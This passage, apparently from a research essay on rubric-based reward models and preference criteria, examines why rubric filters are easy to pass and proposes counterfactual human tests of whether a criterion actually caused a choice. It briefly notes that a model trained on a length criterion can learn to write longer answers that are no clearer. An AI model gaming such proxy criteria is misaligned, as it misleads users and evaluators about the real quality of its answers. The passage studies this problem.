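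The filter is also easy to pass, because the model that checks a rubric may pick the annotator's choice without using the rubric. If it would do so 70% of the time, even an empty rubric would pass 70% of the time. When Rubric-RM judges a new pair, it processes both outputs before it writes the criteria, so the criteria may be biased towards the output it would have picked without them.

Discarding failed rubrics is useful when the recorded choice was a mistake, but some rubrics may fail because the annotator noticed something that the model can't detect or describe. An expert's subtlest judgements are probably the most likely to be lost this way. Some of the recorded choices also came from reward models and automatic checks rather than people.

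Predicting choices between new outputs is a harder test, and *CoVal* had modest success at it. But a criterion can predict a choice without being the reason for it. If clear explanations usually come in long answers, a criterion about length will predict the choices of someone who cares only about clarity. A model trained on that criterion can then learn to write longer answers that are no clearer.

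The most direct test of a criterion is to change only what an output needs to meet it, then ask people to choose again. The length reversal in *JudgmentBench* did roughly this for one feature. The rewritten outputs in *CoVal* come close to this for the crowd's criteria, since one version used them and the other had the same number of general improvements. Hitzig and colleagues report how well the scores predicted the rankings, but not how often the version using the crowd's criteria beat the other, which would be more informative here.

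For the ibuprofen question, a developer could replace the sentence about food in the long answer with a harmless one of the same length, then show both answers to new annotators. If the long answer won less often than before, the false assurance had helped it win. If it won just as often, the criterion about reassurance matched the original choice but was not the reason for it. Each criterion tested this way needs new human comparisons, so a developer could realistically test only the few with the most weight.
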